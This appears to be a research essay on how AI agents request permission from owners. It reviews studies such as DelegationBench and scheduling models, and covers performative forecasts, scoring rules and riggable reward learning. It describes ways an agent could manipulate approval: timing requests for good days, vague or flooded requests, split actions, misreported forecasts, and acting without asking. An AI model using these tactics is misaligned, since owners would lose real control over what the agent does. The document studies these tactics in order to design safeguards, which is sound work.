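When there are few actions, asking about every one can work better than the alternatives. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those seven. People who had first written standing rules for categories such as spending or deleting blocked about 20 percentage points fewer. People may still want an action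 they didn't request. Among those who decided on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

Standing rules could in principle save the owner from answering the same question repeatedly, and unlike a forecast, they let the owner rather than the agent decide in advance. But Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and yes or no for only 26. People seem to want to decide case by case, so most of the burden of answering individual requests remains.

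If the owner oversees several agents, each new request may also delay another agent's work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* reports that, in its model, coordinating the agents' questions reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The agents in that model ask for missing information rather than permission, but requests for permission would queue in the same way. A rule that requires agents to ask whatever the forecast says can still let a scheduler put urgent requests first, as long as the forecast doesn't affect their order.

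Some companies want to reduce the number of requests instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's proposal to send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. Impact can work as a trigger because the firm can define it in advance. Uncertainty is less suitable if the agent estimates it, since an agent confident that it would be refused might then have no duty to ask. Limiting requests to important actions would also make them rarer, so reviewers would give each one more attention. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, so greater attention is probably only part of the reason.

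### How reliably AI agents ask

A rule in the agent's instructions helps only if the agent follows it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios involving files, purchases, messages and similar tasks. Three computer-science students judged whether an agent should act in each scenario or stop, usually to ask for permission. When most of the students thought the agent should stop, the models chose to act in 20% to 59% of trials, depending on the model. The students often disagreed, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often real users would object.

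Those figures come from models that were judging a proposed action. When the models had to carry out 48 of the tasks themselves with simulated tools, all ten asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of the tasks. The second test also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Nothing in the study suggests that the models asked less because they expected a refusal. Still, an agent that gives sensible answers about when to ask may not ask at those times in practice.

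Clear rules made a large difference. Three of the models were also tested on cases where a written policy determined the right decision, and they averaged at least 97% accuracy across cases that required asking and cases that didn't. This supports a rule such as "ask about any payment above €1,000" over an instruction to ask about "important" payments. The payment system should still enforce the rule, because the tests were short and the models gained nothing from breaking it.

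### Ways around the rule

An agent can comply with the duty to ask while making the request useless. Some hospital staff reportedly did this by telling families little more than that the law required them to ask. Caplan and colleagues cite anecdotal accounts that such requests failed. An agent that wants a yes has no reason to copy them, but an agent with another route that needs no permission might do so to have the log show that it asked. It could also send the request an hour before an offer expires, so that nobody answers in time. The system should treat an unanswered request as a refusal and block the action.

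A tired owner is more likely to approve a request carelessly if it is vague. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its 290 reports to uninformative prompts. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The third-party asker's standard form can prevent this by requiring the agent to state an action's effects in ordinary language. The firm should use the same form for every request, so that the agent can't write a full explanation only when it expects a yes.

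An agent might also plan its actions to avoid the trigger. A rule that adds up related payments can stop it from doing this by splitting a payment, but combinations of different actions are harder to catch. For example, the accounts agent might have permission to copy customer records into a shared folder and, separately, to give an outside consultant access to that folder. Doing both discloses customer data, even though neither step alone sets off the trigger for disclosure.

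*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a system that tracks where data and earlier actions came from and describes what the next action would complete. When the system controlled which actions could run, far fewer unsafe ones went ahead. People who used it to review actions understood them better, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe ones than people who saw the same evidence as an ordinary log. However, the study was too small to be confident about the difference in approvals.

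A trigger based on consequences requires a program that can recognise them. Yan built one that reads each software tool's description and labels what the tool can do, such as spending money or deleting files. In a simulated test of rules that banned each kind of action, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending unclear cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan did not test misleading descriptions, which an agent might write to avoid the trigger.

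The rule can even help an agent hide an important request, because it gives the agent a legitimate reason to send many trivial ones. Turan simulated an attacker who buries one harmful action among routine ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the harmful action got through 40% of the time with 50 routine actions around it. When the system sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100. A narrow trigger therefore protects against deliberate flooding as well as ordinary reviewer fatigue. The firm could also present large or irreversible plans separately, early in the day and before any routine requests.

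### Asking about a random share

A compromise is to let the agent skip most of the requests it predicts the owner will reject, but make it ask about a random share of them. In the 100-request example, a 25% share would add five requests a week instead of 20, and the owner would approve 1.5 of the five on average. Each sampled plan represents four, so the firm can estimate that the owner would have approved 76 + 4 × 1.5 = 82 of the 100 plans, which is the correct figure.

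The estimate takes time to become reliable. After ten weeks, the firm would have 50 sampled answers and would know the share of mistaken "no" forecasts to within about 13 percentage points. After a year, with 260 answers, the margin would be about 6 points. By then, the agent would have dropped about 234 plans that the owner wanted.

Sampling can also reduce the gain from waiting for a good day. Suppose the agent in the good-day example holds back its plan on every other day, but each time there is a probability s that it has to ask anyway. If a refusal is final, the chance V that the plan eventually gets a yes satisfies

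V = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × [0.3s + (1 − s)V].

The first term covers good days. On other days, the agent either has to ask, with a 30% chance of success, or waits and faces the same prospects the next day. Solving for V gives

V = (0.24 + 0.21s) / (0.3 + 0.7s).

The table shows this chance alongside the effect on the 100 weekly requests.

| Share of forecast refusals that the agent must ask about | Requests a week | Wanted plans dropped a week | Chance of a yes when the agent waits for a good day |
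|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 6 | 80% |
| 10% | 82 | 5.4 | 71% |
| 25% | 85 | 4.5 | 62% |
| 50% | 90 | 3 | 53% |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 45% |

A share of 25% removes about half of the gain from good timing with a quarter of the extra requests. It does much less to return decisions to the owner, because 15 plans a week are still decided by the forecast alone. Those 15 must count as refused, because if the agent could carry them out by a route that needs no permission, it would have a reason to forecast a refusal whenever it wanted to avoid asking the owner.

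The agent has to register each plan before the draw, and the draw needs the same protection as a draw that sets random times. The firm should also draw separately for each plan. If it picked five plans a week from the whole pool, the agent could make an important plan unlikely to be chosen by filling the pool with trivial ones.

The share of decisions the agent asks about regardless of its forecast can depend on the stakes. If a plan would be hard or impossible to reverse, the agent should always ask, because one missed decision may matter more than months of interruptions. For small purchases, a share of 10% would add two requests a week, and the owner's answers would still show over time whether the agent is wrong about what the owner wants.

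## Telling the person what the AI predicts

Under an ask-regardless rule, the owner sees every plan that sets off the trigger, but doesn't know what answer the agent expected. If the agent has to disclose its forecast, the owner learns this too. Suppose the accounts agent has waited for a good day to ask, and must state in its request that it puts the chance of a yes at 80% today and 30% on an ordinary day. The owner can ask "why now?" and correct for the timing. They might read the plan again, put off the answer, or think about what they would have said on an ordinary day.

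Disclosure delays nothing, and the agent may still pick a day for a good reason, such as the arrival of the monthly figures. But the protection depends on what the owner does with the information. If they move a share d of these good-day requests to a randomly drawn day, the chance of a yes is

(1 − d) × 0.8 + d × 0.45.

Moving half of them lowers it to 62.5%. To get back to 45%, the owner would have to move them all, which amounts to a random schedule.

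Comparing days can also help the owner decide how sceptical to be. Suppose that on a good day they approve everything they would approve on an ordinary day, plus some other requests. Of 80 approvals on good days, they would have given 30 on any day, and the other 50 depended on their mood. The forecasts don't show which approvals those 50 are, but an owner who knows the proportion has reason to recheck all 80.

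### What the AI could disclose

The owner can learn little about timing from today's forecast alone. A forecast of 80% may mean that the agent waited for a good day, or that the owner likes the plan on any day. Forecasts for other days let the owner tell these apart, because a plan the owner always likes would have a forecast near 80% throughout the month. If there is room for only two numbers, the most useful are today's forecast and the average over all days, here 80% and 45%.

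The agent could also give its reason for the timing. Reasons are easy to understand but hard to check, because an agent with two reasons can state only the more respectable one. If it says it asked on Friday because the week's figures were complete, the owner can request its forecast for another day when they will also be complete. If that forecast is 35%, the complete figures don't explain why the forecast for Friday was 80%.

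A record of the AI's accuracy helps the owner decide how much to trust its predictions. For the agent that classifies days correctly 80% of the time, the true chance of a yes is 62% on the days it marks as good and about 35% on the rest. If it announces 80% and 30%, its forecasts are overconfident, and the owner would eventually be able to see this from a log of the forecasts and their own answers.

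However, an accurate record of predictions is not evidence that an agent times its requests fairly. An agent has a perfect record if it asks only on days when the person is more likely to agree, predicts an 80% chance of a yes each time, and gets a yes four times out of five.

Each prediction gives the owner more to read, and a tired owner might use it as a shortcut. An owner who sees "97% likely to approve" beside a request may assume the request is routine and approve it without reading it.

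### When the forecast changes the answer

That owner's answer depends partly on the forecast, which makes an honest forecast harder to give. Let f(q) be the chance of a yes after the owner hears the forecast q. The forecast is still true once the owner has heard it only if

f(q) = q.

Mathematicians call such a q a fixed point. Suppose the owner tends to go along with the agent's expectation, so that f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. If the agent says nothing, let the chance of a yes be 45%. When the agent honestly announces 45%, the chance rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 52.5%, and the forecast is already wrong. Announcing 52.5% raises it to about 56%. The only forecast that stays true solves

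q = 0.3 + 0.5q, which gives q = 0.6.

The agent can therefore be honest and still raise its chance of a yes from 45% to 60% by announcing its forecast. Disclosure is meant to guard against selective asking, but here it also influences the person beforehand.

Social scientists argued about this problem long before AI. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. Two replies in 1954 argued that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about market prices. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both proofs assume that the predicted quantity stays within limits and that the reaction is continuous, meaning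 that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome.

For a yes-or-no answer, f(q) is a probability between 0 and 1, so f(q) − q is zero or more at q = 0 and zero or less at q = 1. If f has no jumps, the difference must be zero at some q from 0 to 1, and the forecast at that point is true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) add in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that there is only one such forecast if the chance of a yes always moves by less than the forecast does. That is the case here, because each extra point of forecast adds half a point to the chance of a yes.

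These results prove that a true forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know everything about how people will react to the announcement, including how far they will believe it. To disclose its forecasts honestly, an agent would therefore have to learn how each owner responds to them, and it would need the same knowledge to steer the owner.

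We also can't assume that owners will go along with a forecast. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, describes how voters who see polls may move towards the leading party (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). But polls predict what other people will do, while a permission forecast predicts the reader's own decision, so we can't use the voting research to determine which way an owner would move.

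### An owner who does the opposite

Some reactions leave no true forecast. An owner who resents being predicted might always say yes if the forecast is below 50% and no otherwise, so that any forecast makes the opposite answer certain. The proofs from 1954 don't apply, because the reaction jumps at 50%. If the owner resisted more gradually, with f(q) = 1 − q, a forecast of 50% would be true.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can cope with jumps by randomising. With the contrary owner, the agent could announce 49% or 51% at random, with equal probability. The owner would say yes to half the requests and the average forecast would be 50%, so the forecasts would be right on average but useless. Perdomo constructs a case in which such forecasts pass every test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike, yet explain none of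 the variation in outcomes.

Few owners would contradict an agent on principle, but a sensible precaution can also make a true forecast impossible. Suppose the owner moves any request with a forecast above 70% to a random day. On a good day, an honest forecast of 80% would trigger the postponement and lower the chance of success to 45%. If the agent forecast 45% instead, the request would go ahead with an 80% chance. An agent that announces 70% also avoids the delay and keeps the full advantage of its timing.

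The agent can solve this problem by giving a separate forecast for each thing the owner might do, for instance 80% if they answer today and 45% if they wait for a random day. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that correct conditional forecasts exist when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action named in the condition. In the paper's example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases may lead the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, but separate forecasts with and without distancing can both be right. The agent's two forecasts also stay correct if they influence only whether the owner waits. The original problem returns if they also change the owner's view of the plan.

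### Several forecasts that would all come true

An owner who takes strong cues from the agent presents the reverse problem. Suppose f is 0.2 for any forecast up to 40%, rises in a straight line to 0.8 at a forecast of 60%, and stays at 0.8 above that. Announced forecasts of 20% and 80% are then both accurate. So is 50%, because on the sloping part f(q) = 0.2 + 3(q − 0.4), which equals q at 50%.

Three forecasts would therefore come true if announced, and the agent can announce any of them without lying. Announcing 80% gets it four times as many approvals as announcing 20%. The middle forecast is unstable, because a small error in it moves the owner's chance of approving even further away. If the agent announces 51%, the chance of a yes becomes 53%. If it then announces 53%, the chance becomes 59%, and an agent that kept updating its forecast would soon reach 80%.

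Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar example, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect others to do so, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the danger lies in this freedom to choose, because people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced by its predictions. Heitzig proposes that the AI report a range set by a predetermined rule. In simple cases, the range runs from the chance if nothing is announced to the forecast reached by repeatedly updating from there. If the owner with three true forecasts would say yes 45% of the time without hearing a forecast, updating leads from 45% to 35% and then to 20%, so the AI would report "20% to 45%". A variant that includes every true forecast would give 20% to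 80%.

An owner can learn from the second range that their answer depends heavily on what the agent announces, even though the range looks uninformative. A drawback of the rule is that an owner may react differently to a range than to a number, so the agent has to estimate that reaction as well. An agent that misreports the reaction can still shift the range.

### What people do when they learn of a prediction or a motive

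No known experiment has tested whether people change their answer to a permission request after seeing an AI's prediction of it. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people learned that a prediction existed, why someone had chosen the timing, or what an adviser stood to gain.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four online studies with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. In the basic task, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They knew that an AI had already predicted their choice, but not what it had predicted. They also knew that Box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. Their choice couldn't change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

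In the first study, 41 of 100 participants gave up the dollar and took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, which had 601 participants, 42–45% took only Box B with the AI, compared with 15% with a random process. Participants expected the AI to predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time, although nobody had told them how accurate it was and it made no real predictions.

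The experiment resembles a disclosed forecast but differs in two ways. Participants never saw the prediction before choosing, and it determined how much money was in the box, whereas an owner's payoff doesn't depend on what the agent forecast. The experiment therefore can't show whether disclosure would produce more approvals or fewer, but it does suggest that a line such as "I have predicted your answer" can change how people decide, even without a number.

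Schleiter and Tavits, in *Voter Reactions to Incumbent Opportunism*, tested how people react to learning about opportunistic election timing. Between 2015 and 2017, they ran four survey experiments with 7,691 British adults in total. In the basic version, everyone read about a country with a strong economy. Some read that its parliament had reached the end of its term, while others read that the governing party had called an election two years early "given the strength of the economy". Everyone then rated from 1 to 5 how likely the information made them to vote for the governing party.

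In the first three experiments, opportunistic timing lowered support by 0.21 points. People also rated the election as less fair to voters, by 0.66 points, and to other parties, by 0.76 points, and the average rating fell from "quite fair" to "neither fair nor unfair". In the fourth experiment, changing the economy from strong to mixed reduced support about six times as much as opportunistic timing did. People who read about a strong economy still leaned towards the government on average, even when they knew about the timing.

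This is closer to disclosing the reason for the timing than disclosing a forecast, because respondents had to infer that the government expected to win. The vote was also imaginary and set in another country. Still, the results suggest that people can recognise opportunistic timing, dislike it and approve anyway, which fits the electoral gain from timing.

Experiments on conflicts of interest give a stronger reason for caution. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly. Advisers with a better view gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the exaggeration. One explanation is that advisers felt freer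 to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing could look like accusing the adviser of bias, and some people felt they should help the adviser. The pressure weakened when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when people decided in private, and when they could change their minds later.

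These advisers were human, and they disclosed a motive rather than a prediction. An owner may worry less about offending an accounts agent than a human adviser. But the agent's developer could still use disclosure as an excuse, and might feel free to build an agent that times its requests aggressively as long as each one includes a forecast. The remedies are easy to copy. The scheduler or third-party asker can present the forecast instead of the agent, and the owner can answer without the agent watching and have a day to withdraw an approval.

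### Scoring the forecasts

An agent that wants a yes also has a reason to misreport its prediction. If the owner's chance of saying yes is 0.3 + 0.5q, where q is the announced prediction, the agent could raise that chance from 60% to 80% by announcing 100%. An agent that wanted to hide selective asking could announce 45% every day.

The obvious remedy is to compare forecasts with answers. The Brier score charges a forecaster the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. If the true chance is p and the forecast doesn't affect it, the average charge is

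p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q = p. On a good day, an honest 80% costs 0.16 on average, and a false 45% costs about 0.28. Scoring rules that reward honesty in this way are called strictly proper.

They lose this property when the forecast moves the answer. With the reaction 0.3 + 0.5q, the average charge works out as

f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = 0.3 − 0.1q.

The agent's expected penalty keeps falling as its forecast rises, so it does best by announcing 100%, even though the real chance of approval is then 80%. An agent that cares only about its score would exaggerate just as much as one that wants approvals. The table shows the effect for several kinds of owner.

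| How the owner reacts to the forecast q | True forecasts | Forecast with the best score | Chance of a yes after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it on a good day | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| f = 0.3 + 0.5q | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| f = 0.2 + 0.5q | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Does the opposite | None | 50% | 0% |
| Takes strong cues | 20%, 50%, 80% | 20% or 80% | 20% or 80% |

In the second and third rows, the agent scores better by making the answer more predictable, whether that answer is yes or no. In the last row, 20% and 80% score the same, so even a slight interest in approval would make the agent prefer 80%.

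Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this weakness for some reactions, even ones with a single true forecast. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. They also show that if a forecast has two possible outcomes and its influence has a known limit, a rule can bring the best report as close to the truth as desired. With more than two outcomes, this is impossible. A permission request has two outcomes if the owner must say yes or no, and three if they can also postpone.

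*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that penalises misreports in proportion to the square of their size. One of Chan's models includes the owner in the second row as a special case. If the penalty for a misreport of size d is k × d² / 2, the best report is 0.6 + 0.1/k, or 70% when k is 1 and 65% when k is 2. A harsher penalty brings the best report closer to the true 60%, but never all the way. Chan's solution is to replace the accuracy reward with a flat one and keep the audit penalty, which makes 60% the best report.

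That works only if the agent gains nothing else from its forecast. If a yes is worth 1 to the agent and k is 2, it does best by announcing 85% even with the flat reward. The auditor also has to know the true forecast to penalise departures from it, and Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the chance it produces. With two independent answers, y₁ and y₂, to similar requests that carried the same forecast, one such estimate is

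(q − y₁)(q − y₂).

On average this equals (q − f)², which is zero only for a true forecast. The firm would need pairs of comparable requests. It still couldn't use the method to choose between 20%, 50% and 80% for an owner who takes strong cues, because all three would score zero.

Conditional forecasts need a further precaution because, if the owner answers today, nobody learns what they would have said on a random day. An agent that wants an immediate answer could falsely claim, undetected, that waiting makes no difference. The firm can test such claims by moving a random share of requests to another day, whatever the owner prefers, as in the statistical test for selective asking.

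### Sealed forecasts

Most of these problems disappear if the owner doesn't see the forecast before answering. In a sealed system, the agent gives its forecast to an auditor, who opens it after the owner answers. The forecast can't change the answer, so an ordinary Brier score again rewards honesty, at least for an agent that cares only about its score.

The procedure should also cover days when the agent doesn't ask. From the day a plan is ready, the agent would file a forecast every morning until it asks. The auditor could then compare the forecasts for days when the agent asked with those for days when it waited. In the good-day example, these would be 80% and 30%, and the auditor would see the pattern after a few plans.

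An agent could hide strategic timing by forecasting an 80% chance of approval every morning, since forecasts are scored only on days when it makes a request. Using a random draw to make it ask on some of the days it would otherwise skip would fix this. When the real chance is 30%, an honest forecast has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for a forecast of 80%.

The idea has a precedent in research on AI oracles, systems that only answer questions. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) propose an oracle that earns its reward only when, by chance, nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from a self-fulfilling prophecy. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the oracle therefore always gives the answer that best predicts what will happen if nobody reads it.

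A firm could use the same method to combine sealed and open forecasts. Suppose that after a program prepares each forecast, a random draw hides it from the owner one time in ten, and the firm scores only the hidden forecasts. With the reaction 0.3 + 0.5q, the program's best report is then 45%, the chance of a yes without any announcement. The owner sees that number the other nine times.

Heitzig objects that such a forecast describes a situation that no longer holds once the person reads it. This is a serious objection if the owner wants to know what will happen next, since an owner who reads a forecast of 45% has a 52.5% chance of agreeing. But an owner who wants to judge the timing of the request needs to know how likely they were to agree before anyone mentioned a forecast, which is what this forecast estimates.

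The program that makes the forecasts must gain nothing from approvals. Otherwise, it could accept a worse score on the hidden tenth of its forecasts to get more approvals on the rest. It should therefore be separate from the agent seeking approval. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden. If the owner got a forecast from another assistant in those cases, the first program would be predicting the owner's reaction to that forecast instead.

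A fully sealed forecast can't influence the owner, but it can't warn them either. The owner might approve the new payment service on a good day, and the auditor might discover a month later that the agent had waited for a good day to ask. The auditor can restrict the agent in future, but the firm may already have moved its accounts, and the owner had no chance to question the timing before approving.

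For decisions that can wait a little, the auditor could open the forecast after the owner answers but before the agent acts. The owner would see that the agent had predicted an 80% chance of approval that day and 30% on an ordinary day, and could withdraw the approval. If the owner had to confirm it on a random day and decided afresh, the plan would go ahead 0.8 × 0.45 = 36% of the time. That is below the 45% for a single request on a random day, so the review should also cover a sample of refusals, as with repeat requests.

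A forecast can still influence later answers once it has been opened. In the fourth study by Naito and Shirado, 201 people played the box game five times and learned the AI's prediction after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share of this group who took only Box B fell over the rounds, so the AI seemed to become more accurate although its predictions never changed. The fall may have been ordinary learning, since Box B was empty every time. Even so, 31% took only Box B in the last round, twice the share in the earlier study's random condition. An auditor could reduce such effects by opening forecasts in batches, perhaps once a quarter, but the owner would then learn of selective asking later.

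Daily forecasts of how agreeable the owner will be are in effect a record of their moods, which a salesperson or another agent could use to time a request. The auditor should keep the lodged forecasts away from anyone who makes requests, and delete the daily figures once they have been scored.

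## Removing what the AI gains from a yes

Schedules, third-party askers, duties to ask and disclosed forecasts limit what an agent can do to get a yes, but the agent still gains from getting one. A rival view is that such rules don't fix the underlying problem, because a capable agent that gains from approval will keep finding gaps in them. On this view, the developer should build the agent so that it can't gain from choosing when or whom to ask.

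The simplest way would be to reward the agent equally for either answer. Suppose it earns a for a yes and b for a no, and the chance of a yes on a given day is p. Its expected reward for asking that day is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b).

If a and b are equal, p drops out and the agent gains nothing by asking on a good day rather than a bad one. But the agent then has no reason to propose plans the owner would like, because it gets as much for a careless plan as for a sound one. The owner's answer has to guide the agent without giving it a reason to influence which answer the owner gives.

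### A child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a mathematical problem. A reward function is a rule that scores an agent's behavior and so defines its goal. Some agents learn their reward function from people while already acting on it. People's answers then determine what counts as success, so an agent that can influence those answers can choose an easier goal.

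Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child scores 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if "doctor". A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" will ask the mother. The child learns nothing and in effect chooses the goal by choosing the parent, much as an agent chooses its answer by asking a lenient manager.

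The child will do so even at a loss. If asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point whichever career is right, she becomes the worse parent to ask under either goal, but the child still asks her and scores 9 instead of 1.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent can shift the expected result through its own choices, such as whom it asks, and *unriggable* if it can't. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the agent's control determine the right goal, so the agent can learn the goal by asking but can't change it.

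In symbols, let π be the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), ξ its initial beliefs about the world, hₘ what has happened so far, and hₙ a complete history of actions and answers. After hₙ, several reward functions may still be possible, and e(hₙ) is their average, weighted by probability. The process is unriggable if, from every starting point hₘ, the sum over all complete histories

Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × e(hₙ)

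is the same for every policy π. In the good-day example, the chance of a yes is 45% under one policy and 80% under another, so the process is riggable.

An uninfluenceable process needs a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function R in each possible world μ. For every R and every complete history, it must satisfy

P(R | hₙ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent's history appears only in the last factor, as evidence about which world it is in.

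The same child can face any of the three, depending on what it believes about its parents.

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
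| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the middle row, the child can't raise the odds of "banker". But if the parents disagree, the right career still depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world determines it before the child asks.

An agent can exploit this gap. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, and earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains by swapping, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

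Averages can hide manipulation of permission requests too. Suppose the accounts agent makes one request a day for ten days, three of which are good days, and saves the three plans that earn it most for the good days. The owner approves 4.5 requests on average (3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.3), the same as with random timing, so an auditor who looked only at the overall approval rate would see nothing unusual. But the three valuable plans are approved 80% of the time instead of 45%. The formal definition would count this as rigging, because the chance of approval changes for each plan.

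Even an uninfluenceable process doesn't guarantee fair timing. If an agent's permanent goal is to collect as many yeses as possible, nothing it does can change that goal, but it still gains by asking on days when the owner is more likely to say yes. Uninfluenceability helps only if the owner's answer is evidence about the goal and not the goal itself.

### What the agents did in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares. The father stood one square west of the start and the mother two squares east, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1 from the reward. An agent that had asked neither parent gave each career a 50% chance of being the right one.

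The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and built a second, counterfactual agent that pursued whatever she would say if asked. The table shows the score of each agent's best policy.

| What the agents knew about the parents | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, by the correct measure | Counterfactual agent |
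|---|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents disagreed, the standard agent could already predict each parent's answer. It still walked to the mother and back before taking the money, because only her spoken answer could make banking the money its goal. This took five steps instead of one, so the agent scored 9.5 instead of 9.9.

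When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking them. Asking would have made medicine its goal, which was worth at most 1 point. By not asking, it could take the money and count half its value, for a score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the correct measure, it earned nothing and lost 0.1 points for taking one step. This case most closely matches an AI that predicts a refusal and doesn't ask.

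The agent benefited from silence because the rules let it treat both careers as half right when it had no answer. If silence had counted as "doctor", taking the money would have scored −0.1 and fetching the stethoscope 0.9. A firm can therefore remove this incentive by treating the lack of an answer as a refusal. That wouldn't stop an agent from seeking out the parent whose answer would give it a higher score.

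### Counting the answer the owner would have given

The counterfactual agent did better because its own actions couldn't change its goal. Its designers choose a default policy, here walking straight to the mother, and the goal is whatever the agent would have learned by following it. If π₀ is the default policy, the probability of reward function R in world μ is

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h),

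summed over all complete histories h. The policy that the agent actually follows appears nowhere in the formula, so the process is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an envelope. An agent whose goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own goal and put it inside. If the goal is instead whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing a new message achieves nothing.

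For the accounts agent, the default could be for a separate program to put the request to the owner on a random day. The chance that the owner would then say yes is 45%, whether the agent asks on a good day, asks a lenient colleague or stays silent. The agent therefore gains nothing by avoiding the question, just as the counterfactual agent in the grid gained nothing by avoiding its parents when both would say "doctor", and went straight to the stethoscope.

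The designers have to specify that default, which gives them much of the authority over the result. If they had named the father in the grid where the parents disagreed, the standard agent's trip to the money would have scored −0.5 instead of 9.5 by the correct measure. A firm would have to decide who answers, on what kind of day, and what that person reads first. Someone with a stake in approvals could use any of these choices to secure a favorable answer.

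The agent must also predict what would have happened under a policy that nobody follows. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn to do this if people's reactions have stable causes that work the same way in the real and imagined cases. They also warn that the prediction can take a lot of computation.

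### Acting on a yes that nobody gave

In the two grids where the agents knew both answers in advance, the counterfactual agent asked nobody. That seems harmless for the child, because a parent's answer is only evidence about which career is right, and asking for evidence one already has wastes time.

Permission is different because the owner's yes also authorises the plan. An owner who would have said yes hasn't yet agreed to anything. They could still ask about the price, set a condition or change their mind after reading the details. An agent that acts on a predicted yes takes these options away, and the owner may first learn of the new payment service from a bank statement. The prediction can also be wrong, as were about 15% of those made by Wu and colleagues' full model.

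The owner can authorise small matters, such as an assistant reordering printer paper, in advance with a standing permission. People do act on presumed consent in such matters, but a standing permission is actual consent, and the owner can withdraw it.

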